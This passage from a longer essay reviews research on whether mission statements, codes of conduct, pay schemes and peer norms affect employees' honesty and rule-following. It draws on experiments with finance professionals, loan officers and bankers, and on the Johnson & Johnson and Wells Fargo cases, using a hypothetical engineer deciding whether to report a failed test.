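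They then compared these lists with four measures of company performance. Advertised values had no detectable link with profitability, the frequency of class action suits, or Tobin's q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. But companies that advertised integrity had more satisfied customers.

The result for customers fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that formal texts win approval from outsiders. A less cynical explanation is that companies that treat customers well are more likely to advertise integrity. The result for lawsuits is more relevant to the engineer, since a company whose staff hide failed tests should eventually face more suits. But shareholders bring many class actions over financial disclosures, so lawsuits are only a rough measure of product safety. The study is also weak evidence about safety as a stated value, because Guiso and colleagues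 grouped it with health, flexibility and work-life balance.

They argue that the results are weak because claiming a value on a website costs almost nothing, so most companies do it. Suppose, for example, that half of all companies have honest managers, and that 75% of those companies advertise integrity, compared with 65% of the others. Job applicants who see integrity on a company's website should then raise their estimate of the chance that its managers are honest from 50% to only about 54%. A value that nearly every company advertises therefore does little to match workers with missions as Besley and Ghatak's model describes.

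The investment bank Goldman Sachs shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a company lives by its values. On the first page of the prospectus for its stock market listing, Goldman wrote that "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business." Greg Smith, a vice president, later resigned in a newspaper article in which he claimed the bank's culture had virtually disappeared. Goldman disputed this, and Guiso and colleagues note that its employees' answers still placed it among the 100 best companies to work for.

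The three economists measured values as employees saw them, using surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which compiles that list. Their sample covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees. Employees rated, among other things, how well managers kept their word and how honestly they ran the business. Companies with higher ratings on these questions had a higher Tobin's q and higher profits.

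Contented employees may answer every survey question favorably, which researchers call a halo effect. Guiso and colleagues tried to remove it by comparing companies whose employees gave similar answers to an unrelated question, usually whether the workplace was physically safe. The link between integrity and performance remained. But if honest managers make workplaces safer, holding the safety answers constant also removes part of the benefit of their honesty.

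The same surveys yielded a stricter test of the idea that missions matter. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2016) studied 456,666 employees of 429 listed American companies over six years. It defined purpose as employees' shared belief in a goal beyond profit, regardless of the company's official documents, and measured it by their agreement with statements such as "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job". Companies that scored well had therefore already instilled the sense of purpose that a mission statement is supposed to create.

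Even so, companies whose employees had a strong sense of purpose performed no better than others. The researchers then looked at which answers tended to occur together and found two forms of purpose. In some companies, purpose went with camaraderie. In others it went with clarity, meaning that employees thought management had a clear direction, made its expectations plain and gave them the resources to do the job. Only purpose with clarity was associated with better performance.

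| What the researchers measured | Link with Tobin's q | Link with profitability |
|---|---|---|
| Values on the company's website (Guiso and colleagues) | None detected | None detected |
| Employees' view of managers' integrity (Guiso and colleagues) | 0.19 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of integrity | 0.09 standard deviations higher |
| Employees' sense of purpose (Gartenberg and colleagues) | None detected | None, or slightly negative |
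| Purpose with clarity (Gartenberg and colleagues) | Higher | Higher, except in one of the tests that adjusted for the previous year's profitability |

Clarity alone had no link with performance either. The link between performance and purpose combined with clarity came entirely from middle managers and salaried professionals, the group that includes the engineer, and not from senior executives, sales staff or hourly workers. Gartenberg and colleagues also found that more senior employees had a stronger sense of the company's purpose, so the people who approve the mission statement are likely to overestimate how much it means to everyone else.

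None of this establishes cause and effect. Companies volunteer for these surveys in the hope of appearing on a list of best employers, and those in Gartenberg's sample were larger and more profitable than average. A company's success may also give its employees a sense of purpose. The researchers thought this unlikely to explain their result, because the link should then have been strongest among executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most directly on company performance. They also calculated that shares in the companies that scored highest on purpose with clarity would have returned up to 7.6% a year more than expected for their risk.

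This research suggests that a company wanting its engineers to report failed tests may need to give them clarity as well as purpose. An engineer may believe that the product helps people but not know whether management would accept a delay.

### Codes of conduct on paper

A code of conduct ought to be harder to ignore than a mission because it is more specific. But the philosopher John Ladd, whom Kaptein and Schwartz quote, argued in 1985 that codes are useless because people who need one will not follow it and good people already know what to do.

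Ladd's argument is strongest when everyone can see what is right and some people don't care. But an engineer may care and still be unsure whether one odd result counts as a failure, or whom to tell. A rule that requires a same-day report settles both questions. It also keeps the engineer from claiming, as an excuse, that reporting was a matter of private judgment.

The research on codes does not consistently support either Ladd or the optimists. Of the 79 studies that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. About half found at least some benefit, but a count like this gives a questionnaire answered by a few dozen people the same weight as a survey of thousands. It also treats failure to detect an effect as evidence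 that there wasn't one.

The studies also tested different things. In one, 68 of 100 Canadian companies said their code had improved profits, which mainly shows what companies think of their own codes. In another, a survey of 766 American workers, those whose employers had a code reported more ethical behavior around them. In a Norwegian study, employees of companies with codes answered hypothetical dilemmas no differently from other employees. One of the few studies of workplace safety, by McKendall and colleagues in 2002, found that companies with codes did not commit fewer health and safety violations.

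Five of the 79 studies were laboratory experiments. In the best known, by Hegarty and Sims in 1979, 165 business students played managers who had to decide whether to pay kickbacks. Some received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behavior, and others received one that did not mention ethics. Those who got the supportive letter behaved more ethically. This is evidence that words can change choices, although the words came from the boss, as they did in Khan's video.

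A later experiment, from 2018, was less encouraging. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each of which posed an ethical choice. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, when deciding. Those participants made much the same choices as the others.

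The participants had no deadline, no manager waiting and nothing to lose by choosing well, so conditions favored a reminder of the code. It may have failed for Ladd's reason, that most participants already knew which answer was right. If so, the code could do little to improve their answers, and the experiment is weaker evidence about situations in which people are tempted. The code also belonged to a professional society, which had no say over the participants' pay or promotion.

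Kaptein tried to separate the existence of a code from what companies do with it. The explanatory factors in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) were the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and how far senior and local managers built it into the organization. The published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), reports that these factors and the existence of a code together explained 32% of the differences in observed unethical behavior. A code by itself explained very little. The 2009 version describes codes as largely symbolic when only their existence is considered.

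The 32% is probably a generous estimate of what good implementation achieves, because influence can also run in the other direction. Employees who see colleagues cheating may conclude that managers do not take the code seriously. Kaptein had also worked as a consultant, helping more than 40 companies develop codes. His finding that a code alone does little is more credible for that reason, since it hardly encouraged companies to write one. His finding that companies should communicate and embed their codes fit better with his professional interests.

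In a 2010 meta-analysis of research on unethical choices at work, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño found that having a code of conduct had no detectable effect on those choices after they accounted for other features of the organization. But employees whose organizations enforced their codes made fewer unethical choices.

### Enforcement as the missing ingredient

Defenders of missions and codes accept much of this evidence, but they argue that researchers have mostly counted documents, a method that would make even an effective mission or code look useless.

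Suppose that 100 companies have codes and 20 enforce them. In companies without a code, 30% of employees break an important rule in a given year. The skeptics are right about the 80 companies with unenforced codes, where the rate is also 30%, but an enforced code halves it to 15%. The average across all 100 companies is then 27%, only three points below the rate in companies without codes. A small survey would easily miss that gap, and its researchers would report that codes don't work, even though enforced codes prevent half of the violations.

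Bart, Bontis and Taggar (2001), in *A model of the impact of mission statements on firm performance*, studied 83 large Canadian and American organizations and found that employees behaved better where people were committed to the mission and where the organization had aligned its structure, policies and procedures with it. Employee behavior in turn had the most direct link with financial performance. An earlier study of 136 large Canadian organizations by Bart and Mark Baetz found that the mission statement itself might be of little value. Their *Does Mission Matter?* (1994) concluded that other conditions had to be met before a mission could have real impact. A review by Braun, Wesche and colleagues (2012) lists several such conditions, including why the organization wrote the statement, how it developed and introduced it, and what employees think of it.

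If a mission works only when a company changes its procedures to match, the procedures may account for the whole effect. An engineer whose company audits test logs and rewards people who report failures might behave just as well without a mission statement. Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) found in a classroom exercise with MBA students that codes influenced decisions only when sanctions were attached, which leaves open whether sanctions alone would have been enough.

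Researchers could test whether a code's text matters by comparing teams that have a code only, audits and penalties only, both, or neither. If the teams with both did no better than those with only audits and penalties, the text would be ceremony. Few studies of codes come close to this design. Khan's mission sessions increased visits without any bonus or penalty, which is evidence against the strongest form of the skeptics' claim.

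The text itself may also have some effect, because a company has trouble enforcing a rule it never wrote down. If a manager disciplines the engineer for marking the test as passed, the engineer can answer that everyone treats a single odd reading that way. A written rule removes that excuse. It also lets a junior colleague who noticed the failure object by pointing to the rule, without accusing anyone of bad character. In the arithmetic of the shortcut, a code of this kind works by raising *p*, the chance of being caught, and *F*, the penalty, even if it leaves *m* at zero.

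Bartkus and colleagues, whose 2004 work Lizares discusses, suggested that much of the value of a mission may come from writing it. Executives who draft one have to agree on their priorities, and may benefit from doing so even if nobody reads the result. On this account, an engineer hired five years later would get the document but not the benefit of drafting it.

### The credo and the Tylenol recall

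The favorite example of those who defend stated missions is Johnson & Johnson, the American health care company. Its chairman, Robert Wood Johnson, wrote a one-page credo in 1943 that put the company's responsibility to patients, doctors and nurses first and to shareholders last. At a meeting in the 1970s, chief executive James Burke challenged senior managers to decide whether they still believed in the credo or should take it off the walls, and they chose to keep it.

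In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson warned the public and recalled about 31 million bottles of the drug, its best-selling painkiller, at a cost of roughly $100 million. James Burke, the chief executive, credited the company's credo with guiding the decision. Tylenol regained most of its market within about a year, and business schools have taught the case ever since.

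The recall is weak evidence about the engineer's choice. A few senior executives made the decision, and they had debated the credo at length a few years earlier. The deaths were already national news and sales of Tylenol had collapsed, so a company with no credo might have recalled the product too. The company was also the victim of a crime and did not have to admit a fault of its own. The engineer alone knows about the fault and has only a few hours to deal with it.

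Johnson & Johnson kept the credo, but its later record was much worse. In late 2008 its subsidiary McNeil discovered that some packets of the painkiller Motrin did not dissolve properly. Instead of announcing a recall, it had contractors visit shops in 2009 and quietly buy the packets. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion to settle criminal and civil cases in the United States. Many of these concerned marketing the antipsychotic drug Risperdal for uses regulators had not approved, including for elderly people with dementia. The company has also faced tens of thousands of lawsuits alleging that its talc powder caused cancer, which it denies.

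The Motrin case is the closest to the engineer's, because the company knew of a defect before its customers did. The case is hard to reconcile with a credo that puts patients first. A defender of the credo could reply that by 2009 managers no longer discussed it as seriously as Burke's executives had. That may be true, but then the credit for 1982 belongs to Burke and those discussions, since the company had the credo both times.

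## The case that pay and targets decide

In the Motrin case, many economists would start with what McNeil's managers stood to lose from an open recall. On this view, people do what their pay and targets favor, and a credo changes little.

### Paying for what an employer can measure

The standard theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may make more items of lower quality or neglect the machines.

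Suppose the engineer divides attention between building the product and checking it, and the company pays

wage = *β* + *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂.

Here *β* is a fixed salary, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are imperfect measures of the building and checking done, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the rates of pay for each. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where an hour of either task is equally tiring. If an hour also adds the same amount to either measure, the engineer will do both tasks only when *α*₁ equals *α*₂. If the company cannot measure checking, *α*₂ is zero, and any bonus for building draws attention away from checking. They show that the best contract may then be a plain salary, even when output is easy to measure and people respond strongly to bonuses. They assume that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus.

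For example, an engineer on a salary might work eight hours a day and willingly spend two of them on checks. If the company then introduces a bonus of $20 for each hour of building, the engineer can earn an extra $40 a day by dropping the checks. If belief in a safety mission makes an hour of checking worth $15 to the engineer, the engineer will still drop the checks, but would keep doing them if the bonus were $10. In this model, a mission protects unmeasured work only while the pay for measured work stays low.

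Real engineers would probably cut back on checks instead of abandoning them, because tasks differ in how tedious they are and the last hour of building is less useful than the first. But the direction of the effect should be the same.

Safety often can't be measured. It is easy to see whether a product launched on time, but not whether a careful check prevented an injury. Customers may not be able to judge the quality of a service either. In her *Submission to APRA's Consultation* (2019) to Australia's banking regulator, Elizabeth Sheedy, a risk researcher at Macquarie University, cited a review of financial advice in which 86% of customers thought they had received good advice, while assessors rated only 3% of it as good.

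### A risk limit and a profit bonus

The closest test of pay against a workplace risk rule is an experiment in *Incentives and culture in risk compliance* (Sheedy, Zhang and Tam, 2019). In it, 269 finance professionals spent an hour making investment decisions. Each participant could consider up to 60 deals, calculating the possible gains and losses. A written policy set the largest loss allowed on any deal. According to a summary by PFL Research, *Profit-first culture study*, 20 of the 60 deals broke the limit, and some of these were very profitable. The researchers told participants that they would check 20% of transactions and penalize any violations they found.

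Some participants received a fixed payment, while others earned pay that rose with the expected profits of their deals, minus any penalties. Fixed pay raised the share of people who always obeyed the limit by as much as 25.1 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and personality. The unadjusted shares, according to PFL Research, were 68.6% on fixed pay and 42.3% on profit-linked pay.

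Profit-linked pay did not lead people to do more useful work. They made 30.3 investments on average, compared with 28.4 for people on fixed pay, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups made the same number of investments that complied with the policy.

The researchers also varied the workplace culture, using a short text and a picture that participants saw at the start and again at regular intervals. Sheedy described the wording in an article for The Conversation. In the profit-focused version, the manager rarely mentioned the risk policy and talked often about meeting the budget. Staff criticized the policy, risk managers had low status, and "colleagues who breach policy are excused if they are top performers". In the risk-focused version, managers and colleagues put risk management first. A third version gave no information about the culture.

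The risk-focused culture raised the share of people who complied by 16.3 percentage points compared with the profit-focused one. None of the five combinations of pay and culture listed in Sheedy's article paired fixed pay with a risk-focused culture. The experiment shows that a risk-focused culture can offset some of the harm from a profit bonus, but not how much it would add without the bonus.

Every participant had the same written limit, but whether they obeyed it depended heavily on pay and on what they read about their managers. This is evidence against expecting a text to work by itself. However, no group worked without a limit, so the experiment cannot show how many violations the limit prevented. Participants also did not read a mission statement, which would say what an organization is for. The culture text they read described how colleagues behaved.

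Violations look less common by another measure, the share of forbidden deals that participants turned down. In *Profit-based incentives hurt compliance*, Yun (2017) reported that this share was 85.9% in the best group, which had fixed pay and no culture text, and 63.7% in the worst, which had profit-linked pay and a profit-focused culture. Even the worst group obeyed the rule most of the time when breaking it was profitable.

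Some people on fixed pay also broke the limit, although they gained nothing by it. Sheedy suggested that they may have made mistakes or enjoyed breaking rules. Mistakes are plausible because participants had to do the sums themselves. FINSIA, the professional body that helped recruit participants, said in an early report on the research, *Are Profit-Based Incentives Compatible with a Risk Culture?* (2017), that people complied more when they had fewer calculations to do. It attributed this to fatigue, which makes temptation harder to resist. An employer could therefore reduce violations by giving tired staff less arithmetic, without changing the bonus or the mission.

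### Pay as a message about colleagues

Sheedy and her colleagues think that a profit bonus makes violations profitable and that staff also treat it as a sign of what the organization really wants. At the end of the session, participants said how far they thought others would comply. In a thesis on the same experiment, Tam (2017) found that these perceptions accounted for at least part of the link between pay and compliance. People on profit-linked pay expected less compliance from others, and people who expected less compliance complied less themselves.

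This fits Bénabou and Tirole's argument that people draw conclusions from the incentives their bosses choose. An engineer who hears "safety before speed" and then learns that the bonus depends on the launch date may conclude that management doesn't mean the slogan. In the rule for the shortcut, the bonus would then raise *b* and also lower *s* and *m*.

The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the effect of pay itself, because the researchers randomly assigned pay but not perceptions. Participants also answered the question after an hour of decisions, and someone who had just broken the limit ten times had a motive to say that everybody does it.

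### Adding compliance to the bonus

A company could keep its bonuses but make part of them depend on following the rules. Banks commonly use a balanced scorecard, which combines sales or profit with other criteria, such as compliance, into a single score. They may also use a compliance gateway, under which only employees who meet a standard of conduct can receive a bonus. Regulators have encouraged both approaches.

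Sheedy, Zhang and Steffan (2022), in *Scorecards, gateways and rankings*, tested both schemes on 318 finance professionals. Participants again considered up to 60 transactions, this time in 20-minute sessions. The researchers measured the number of transactions exactly but checked compliance imperfectly, as a real employer would. Both schemes produced significantly worse compliance than fixed pay.

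| Experiment | Pay | Share of people who complied throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 269 professionals | Fixed | 68.6% |
| 269 professionals | Linked to profit | 42.3% |
| 318 professionals | Fixed | 75% |
| 318 professionals | Balanced scorecard | 62% |
| 318 professionals | Compliance gateway | 51% |

The figures for the later experiment come from Hastie, in *Balanced scorecard remuneration not appropriate for industry*. The two experiments differed in length and in what they rewarded, so rows can be compared only within the same experiment.

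In *How not to police financial services*, published in The Conversation, Sheedy linked the result to Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. She also reported that the scorecard cut compliance by 24% among people who sometimes broke the rules, so it seems to have increased both the number of people who broke them and how often they did so.

Another weakness of a gateway is that it discourages a first violation much more than a tenth. Suppose that each violation has a one-in-five chance of discovery and that a single discovery costs the whole bonus. The first violation reduces the expected bonus by 20%. Someone who has already committed nine has an 87% chance of having lost the bonus, so a tenth reduces its expected value by less than 3% of the full amount. This could explain why people who break the rule keep breaking it, but not why fewer people complied throughout under the gateway than under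 the scorecard.

Real employers may measure compliance even less accurately than the experimenters did. Sheedy told the regulator that managers tend to rate everyone generously to avoid arguments, and may excuse bad behavior in people who sell a lot. She also warned that paying for good scores on a culture survey encourages staff to fake their answers, which ruins the survey as a source of information. Similarly, if a company added "reports safety problems" to its engineers' scorecards, the engineers might file trivial reports to earn points, or file none if the company counted reports as failures.

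Status can distract people too. *Scorecards, Rankings and Gateways*, the working paper for the later experiment, reports that telling participants how their output compared with others' raised productivity. Showing people how their peers behaved did not change how many always followed the rules, but those who sometimes broke them did so more often. *Monetary and Social Incentives in Multi-Tasking* (2020), another experiment with financial professionals, also found hidden drawbacks to paying and ranking people on one task but not on a second task that helped others.

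### When pay changes what people see

The finance professionals knew, or could work out, when a deal broke the limit. The engineer with the failed test has to judge whether the product or the sensor is at fault, and pay can influence that judgment. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) studied how pay affects judgment among 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who made 14,369 decisions on real applications for small business loans. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid.

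The researchers randomly assigned the officers different pay schemes in different sessions. Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, 10 rupees for declining an application and nothing for approving a loan that went bad. A volume scheme rewarded every approval, whether or not the borrower repaid. A stricter scheme rewarded good loans and took away 100 rupees for each bad one. The researchers set the average payout at about one and a half times the officers' usual hourly wage.

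Officers approved 71% of applications under the basic pay scheme and about 8 percentage points more under the volume scheme. The extra loans were lower in quality and reduced the profit per loan by up to 5% of the typical loan size. With a penalty for bad loans, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve applications from borrowers who later defaulted.

Officers also scored each application for credit risk. The scores did not affect their pay, and the researchers told them that session staff would never review the scores. Yet officers on the volume scheme gave the same applications safer ratings, by 0.16 standard deviations in the main results and by as much as 0.3 according to the paper's introduction. Cole and colleagues could not tell why. Officers may have looked less carefully for bad signs, worried about approving a loan they had rated poorly, or persuaded themselves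 that the loans they wanted to approve were sound.

The inflated ratings matter for safety because they mislead everyone who later relies on the records. A bank that paid for loan volume would have worse loans that looked safer in its records. Similarly, an engineer with a launch bonus may sincerely conclude that the sensor is faulty and write that in the log. A mission would not help much here, because an engineer who believes the product is safe sees no conflict with the mission.

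But pay explained only part of officers' decisions. As Cole and colleagues point out, an officer who cared only about money would have approved every application under the volume scheme. Officers approved about 79%, so the scheme closed only about a quarter of the gap between the basic rate and 100%. Concern for their careers and reputations seems to have restrained them. Officers also differed widely in diligence. Those at the 75th percentile read about 45% more of each file than those at the 25th, while the stricter pay scheme raised reading by only 8%, or 0.4 sections on an average of about five. Whom the bank hired therefore affected reading more than how it paid them, unless reading cost the officers money.

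The penalty worked because the outcome of each loan became known fairly quickly. More than 90% of defaults came in the first five months. An employer can pay for good judgment when bad judgment shows up that soon, but a rare defect may take years to injure anyone, and by then the engineer may have left. Delay alone weakens the incentive. When the stricter bonus came three months late, officers spent significantly less on information they needed to judge applications.

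### A value statement on top of piece rates

Companies usually have both pay and a mission, and a few laboratory experiments have tested the combination. Khan's health workers gained less from the mission and bonus together than from the bonus alone, which suggests that the two can interfere with each other.

Kachelmeier, Thornock and Williamson (2016), in *Communicated Values as Informal Controls*, gave participants a letter-search task. Some earned a piece rate for correct answers and others a fixed amount. Some also read a statement, which did not affect their pay, that the experimenter valued correct answers. Without the statement, participants on piece rates worked fast, made more mistakes, corrected them along the way, and finished with more correct answers than those on fixed pay. Piece-rate participants who read the statement worked more slowly and carefully from the start, and their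 advantage disappeared.

If only pay mattered, the statement should have had no effect, since it told people to value something they were already paid for. Kachelmeier and colleagues think it changed how participants understood the job. A piece rate by itself leaves workers free to choose their method, and the most profitable one was to rush first and correct later. The statement, which cost the experimenter nothing, ruled out that method by making accuracy sound like a requirement for each answer.

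The researchers describe this as a possible drawback of talking about quality, because the organization got fewer correct answers than it could have. The conclusion is different for the engineer, because rushing and correcting is sensible when mistakes are easy to fix, but a company cannot correct a defect after it has injured a customer. A safety mission is meant to slow employees down in the way that looked like a loss in the letter search.

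More general statements may help or hurt performance, depending on how people are paid. In *Wording and Saliency Matter*, Akinyele, Arnold and Sutton (2020) tested a statement that promoted a sense of belonging to the organization. It raised output among people on fixed pay but lowered it among people on piece rates, and both effects grew when the researchers drew more attention to the statement.

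The same three researchers then studied unrewarded work in *Motivating Unrewarded Task Performance* (2020). In their experiment, business students first did a simple on-screen task for either fixed pay or piece rates, then decoded symbols for no reward. Students who had received fixed pay and read the value statement decoded the most. Among those who had been paid piece rates, the statement reduced unrewarded work. Akinyele and colleagues suggest that people used to being paid for each item may feel cheated when an employer appeals to belonging and asks for free work.

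Reporting a failed test is often unrewarded work of this kind. If the result carries over to engineering, a mission about shared purpose could make salaried engineers more willing to report and engineers on launch bonuses less willing. But decoding symbols measures effort, and the students gave up only a little time. An engineer who reports a failure delays other people's work and may annoy the manager, and the students faced neither pressure.

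In *The More, the Merrier*, Spallek, Bastini and Lachmann (2023) compared a substantive version of a company's corporate social responsibility mission with a symbolic one. The substantive version increased engagement among participants who already cared about social and environmental issues. Money increased engagement when the mission was symbolic, but when it was substantive, money did so only among participants who cared little about those issues.

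This suggests that a substantive mission and a bonus can partly replace each other. It also suggests a limit on what a mission can do by influence alone, because only people who already agreed with the better text responded to it. If a company's engineers care mostly about money, the results favor paying them for caution, provided the company can measure it.

### Larger stakes at Wells Fargo

Employers might object that the stakes in these experiments were small. Sheedy's team paid roughly 300 finance professionals about A$35,000 in total, or a little over A$100 each. When participants broke the limit, no customer lost savings and nobody lost a job.

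Small stakes could bias the results in either direction, because real bonuses are more tempting but real employees also risk dismissal and prosecution. The absence of victims matters especially for missions. Someone who would never risk a customer's safety for money might break a limit in a simulation, so the experiments may understate *m*.

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, told staff in its *Vision & Values* document to do what was right for customers, while its branches set demanding sales targets for accounts and other products. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into its sales practices. Employees had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

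Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed the retail bank's sales culture, its system for judging performance, and aggressive managers. The report came from a committee of four directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling, whose staff conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. It described a growing conflict between the bank's *Vision & Values* and its sales goals. Managers knew the goals were hard to reach, and some called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

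The investigators also found that pressure to meet sales goals, not the bonus, was the reason employees most often gave for cheating. An internal review had already recommended in 2004 that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals and stop threatening to fire people who missed them. So *b* in the rule for the shortcut included keeping one's job. A bank that abolished bonuses but kept firing people for low sales would leave most of the temptation to cheat in place. The fixed pay in Sheedy's experiments came without a sales target, whereas many salaried employees have targets to meet.

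Other evidence from the case counts against the idea that targets alone decide. Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices, Fox Business reported in *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. That was about 1% of the retail bank's staff each year. Many offenders must have escaped detection, but many other employees probably faced the same targets without opening a fake account.

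The directors who wrote the report also had a stake in its conclusions. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) criticized it as a cautious legal document that the bank had produced about itself. Shareholder advisers had recommended votes against all four directors on the committee, which gave the directors reason to blame the managers below them. Their account of the sales goals is easier to trust than their account of what the board knew, because the goals embarrassed the bank whoever was at fault.

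The board took back pay from the executives in charge. Wells Fargo (2017) announced that it would recover a further $28 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. Including earlier measures, the total was more than $180 million. Sheedy favors such arrangements, in which a company delays bonuses and cancels them if misconduct comes to light, because some problems emerge only after the yearly scorecard is complete. But a penalty can change executives' decisions only if they expect it, and at Wells Fargo it came after the accounts had been opened.

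Sheedy quotes Kenneth Hayne, who led Australia's royal commission on misconduct in banking and found that nearly all the conduct he criticized had brought someone a financial benefit. But scandals are a biased sample, because an inquiry into misconduct does not examine the employees who had the same incentives and behaved well. The randomized experiments are therefore better evidence that pay causes violations, while Wells Fargo is better evidence that the effect can persist when jobs and customers are at stake.

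### Who takes a job without a bonus

All the experiments assigned pay schemes to people who had already agreed to take part, so they could not show whether pay affects who takes a job. Sheedy argues that performance pay can attract self-interested people who are willing to sacrifice outsiders' interests. If so, her experiments understate what a bank would gain over the years by paying fixed salaries.

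A bank that dropped its bonuses might lose its most productive staff to competitors. Sheedy found that fixed pay did not reduce output, but her participants worked for only an hour and could not leave for a better offer. The Zambian recruitment experiment by Ashraf and colleagues gives some support for keeping material rewards, since the prospect of a career attracted more talented health workers without making those hired any less caring. Promotion takes longer to earn than an annual bonus, and Sheedy recommends it as an alternative because managers can judge a candidate's conduct over several years.

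Employees on a fixed salary can still have a financial interest in a risky launch. Those who own shares, as many AI lab staff do, gain when the company's value rises. An engineer might turn down a launch bonus on principle and still have most of their savings in shares whose value the release could affect.

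## The case that colleagues and managers decide

Sheedy's finance professionals obeyed a risk limit more often after reading about colleagues who took risk seriously, although the text did not change their pay. Researchers who think *s* is the main term in the rule for the shortcut believe colleagues have the same effect in real workplaces. In their view, the engineer with the failed test notices what teammates do with failed tests and what the manager asks about, and a mission affects the engineer's decision only if it changes one of those things.

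### Reminding bankers of their job

A peer norm is what employees believe their colleagues do and approve of. Researchers can rarely assign people new colleagues at random, so the economists Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal studied these norms indirectly. They started from Akerlof and Kranton's idea that people have several identities, each with its own norms. If bankers follow the norms of whichever identity is most on their mind, reminding them of their job should reveal the norms of banking.

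An experiment published in 2014 involved 128 employees of a large international bank. About half, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The rest answered seven questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing in advance which side would pay. They could claim up to $200, and nobody could check their answers.

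Employees who got no reminder of work reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is close to what honest people would report. Those who got the reminder reported 58.2%. Villeval (2014), in *Professional identity can increase dishonesty*, puts the estimated share of cheats at 16% without the reminder and 26% with it. According to a University of Zurich summary, 80 employees of other banks behaved similarly, while 133 people from other industries were no less honest after thinking about their jobs. Large banks have codes of conduct that require honesty, so cheating should have fallen if thinking about work had mainly brought the code to mind.

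The 128 bank employees also did an investment task, which Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2017) analyzed in *Do Professional Norms in the Banking Industry Favor Risk-taking?* Each had $200 and could invest any part of it in an asset with an even chance of paying back 2.5 times the stake or nothing. The reminder made bankers more cautious, and the result held in a new sample from other banks.

| Participants | Task | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
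|---|---|---|---|
| 128 employees of one large bank | Winning coin tosses reported | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| The same 128 employees | Share of money invested in the risky asset | 66% | 52% |
| 142 employees of other banks | Share of money invested in the risky asset | 70% | 54% |
| 133 people from other industries | Share of money invested in the risky asset | 63% | 71% (could be due to chance) |

So the same few questions made the same group of people less honest and less willing to gamble. The amount each person invested was unrelated to the number of wins they reported. A regulator who measured only lottery choices would have concluded that banking culture makes people careful. The coin toss is closer to the engineer's situation, because both involve a false entry that nobody else can check.

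The cheating result has not held up well. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the same experiment with 768 employees of two commercial banks, one in the Asia Pacific region and one in the Middle East. They found no significant difference between bankers who had thought about work and those who had thought about leisure. Maurer's smaller study of German cooperative banks also did not confirm the original finding. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argued that even the original result does not prove that banks have a bad culture, because bankers who maximize their winnings may be doing what their profession requires.

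The failed replication has its own weakness, since only two of the 27 financial institutions approached took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least likely to volunteer. Both results could be right if norms differ from bank to bank, but a theory that fits either result gains little support from them.

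An, Jiang and Xu (2021), in *Professional Norms and Risk-taking of Bank Employees*, looked for such differences within the new data. The 768 bankers had also divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe and a risky asset, and had guessed how much their colleagues would put at risk. On average, the reminder had no detectable effect on their investments. Among the 48% who expected colleagues to put more at risk than they did, it raised risky investment by 5.2 percentage points, from an average of about 37%. It did not significantly change the other bankers' investments, and the pattern did not appear among 514 people in other jobs.

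This is weaker evidence than it looks that people move toward what they think their colleagues do. The bankers gave their guesses after the reminder, and An and colleagues sorted them by comparing those guesses with the bankers' own investments. Suppose a banker expects colleagues to invest 50% and would normally invest 55%. If the reminder makes the banker cut this to 45%, the banker moves into the group that expects colleagues to take more risk than they do themselves. That group invests only 37% on average, so the newcomer raises its average, and the reminder seems to have encouraged risk although it made this banker more careful. An and colleagues found that the reminder did not change the size of the group, but equal numbers of people could have moved in and out. The bankers were also investing imaginary money.

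### Misconduct that spreads between colleagues

Company mergers provide better evidence because they give some employees new colleagues they did not choose. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, a 2015 draft of a paper published in 2018, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham studied American financial advisers through 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They counted an adviser as having committed fraud if a customer made a written complaint, usually about something like unauthorized trading or misleading advice, that was not dismissed or withdrawn.

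Their method depends on firms having several branches. Suppose two firms merge, and both have branches in Boston and Chicago. One firm's Boston advisers now work beside people with a record of fraud, while its Chicago advisers get new co-workers with clean records. Both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger, so a later difference between them probably comes from their new surroundings.

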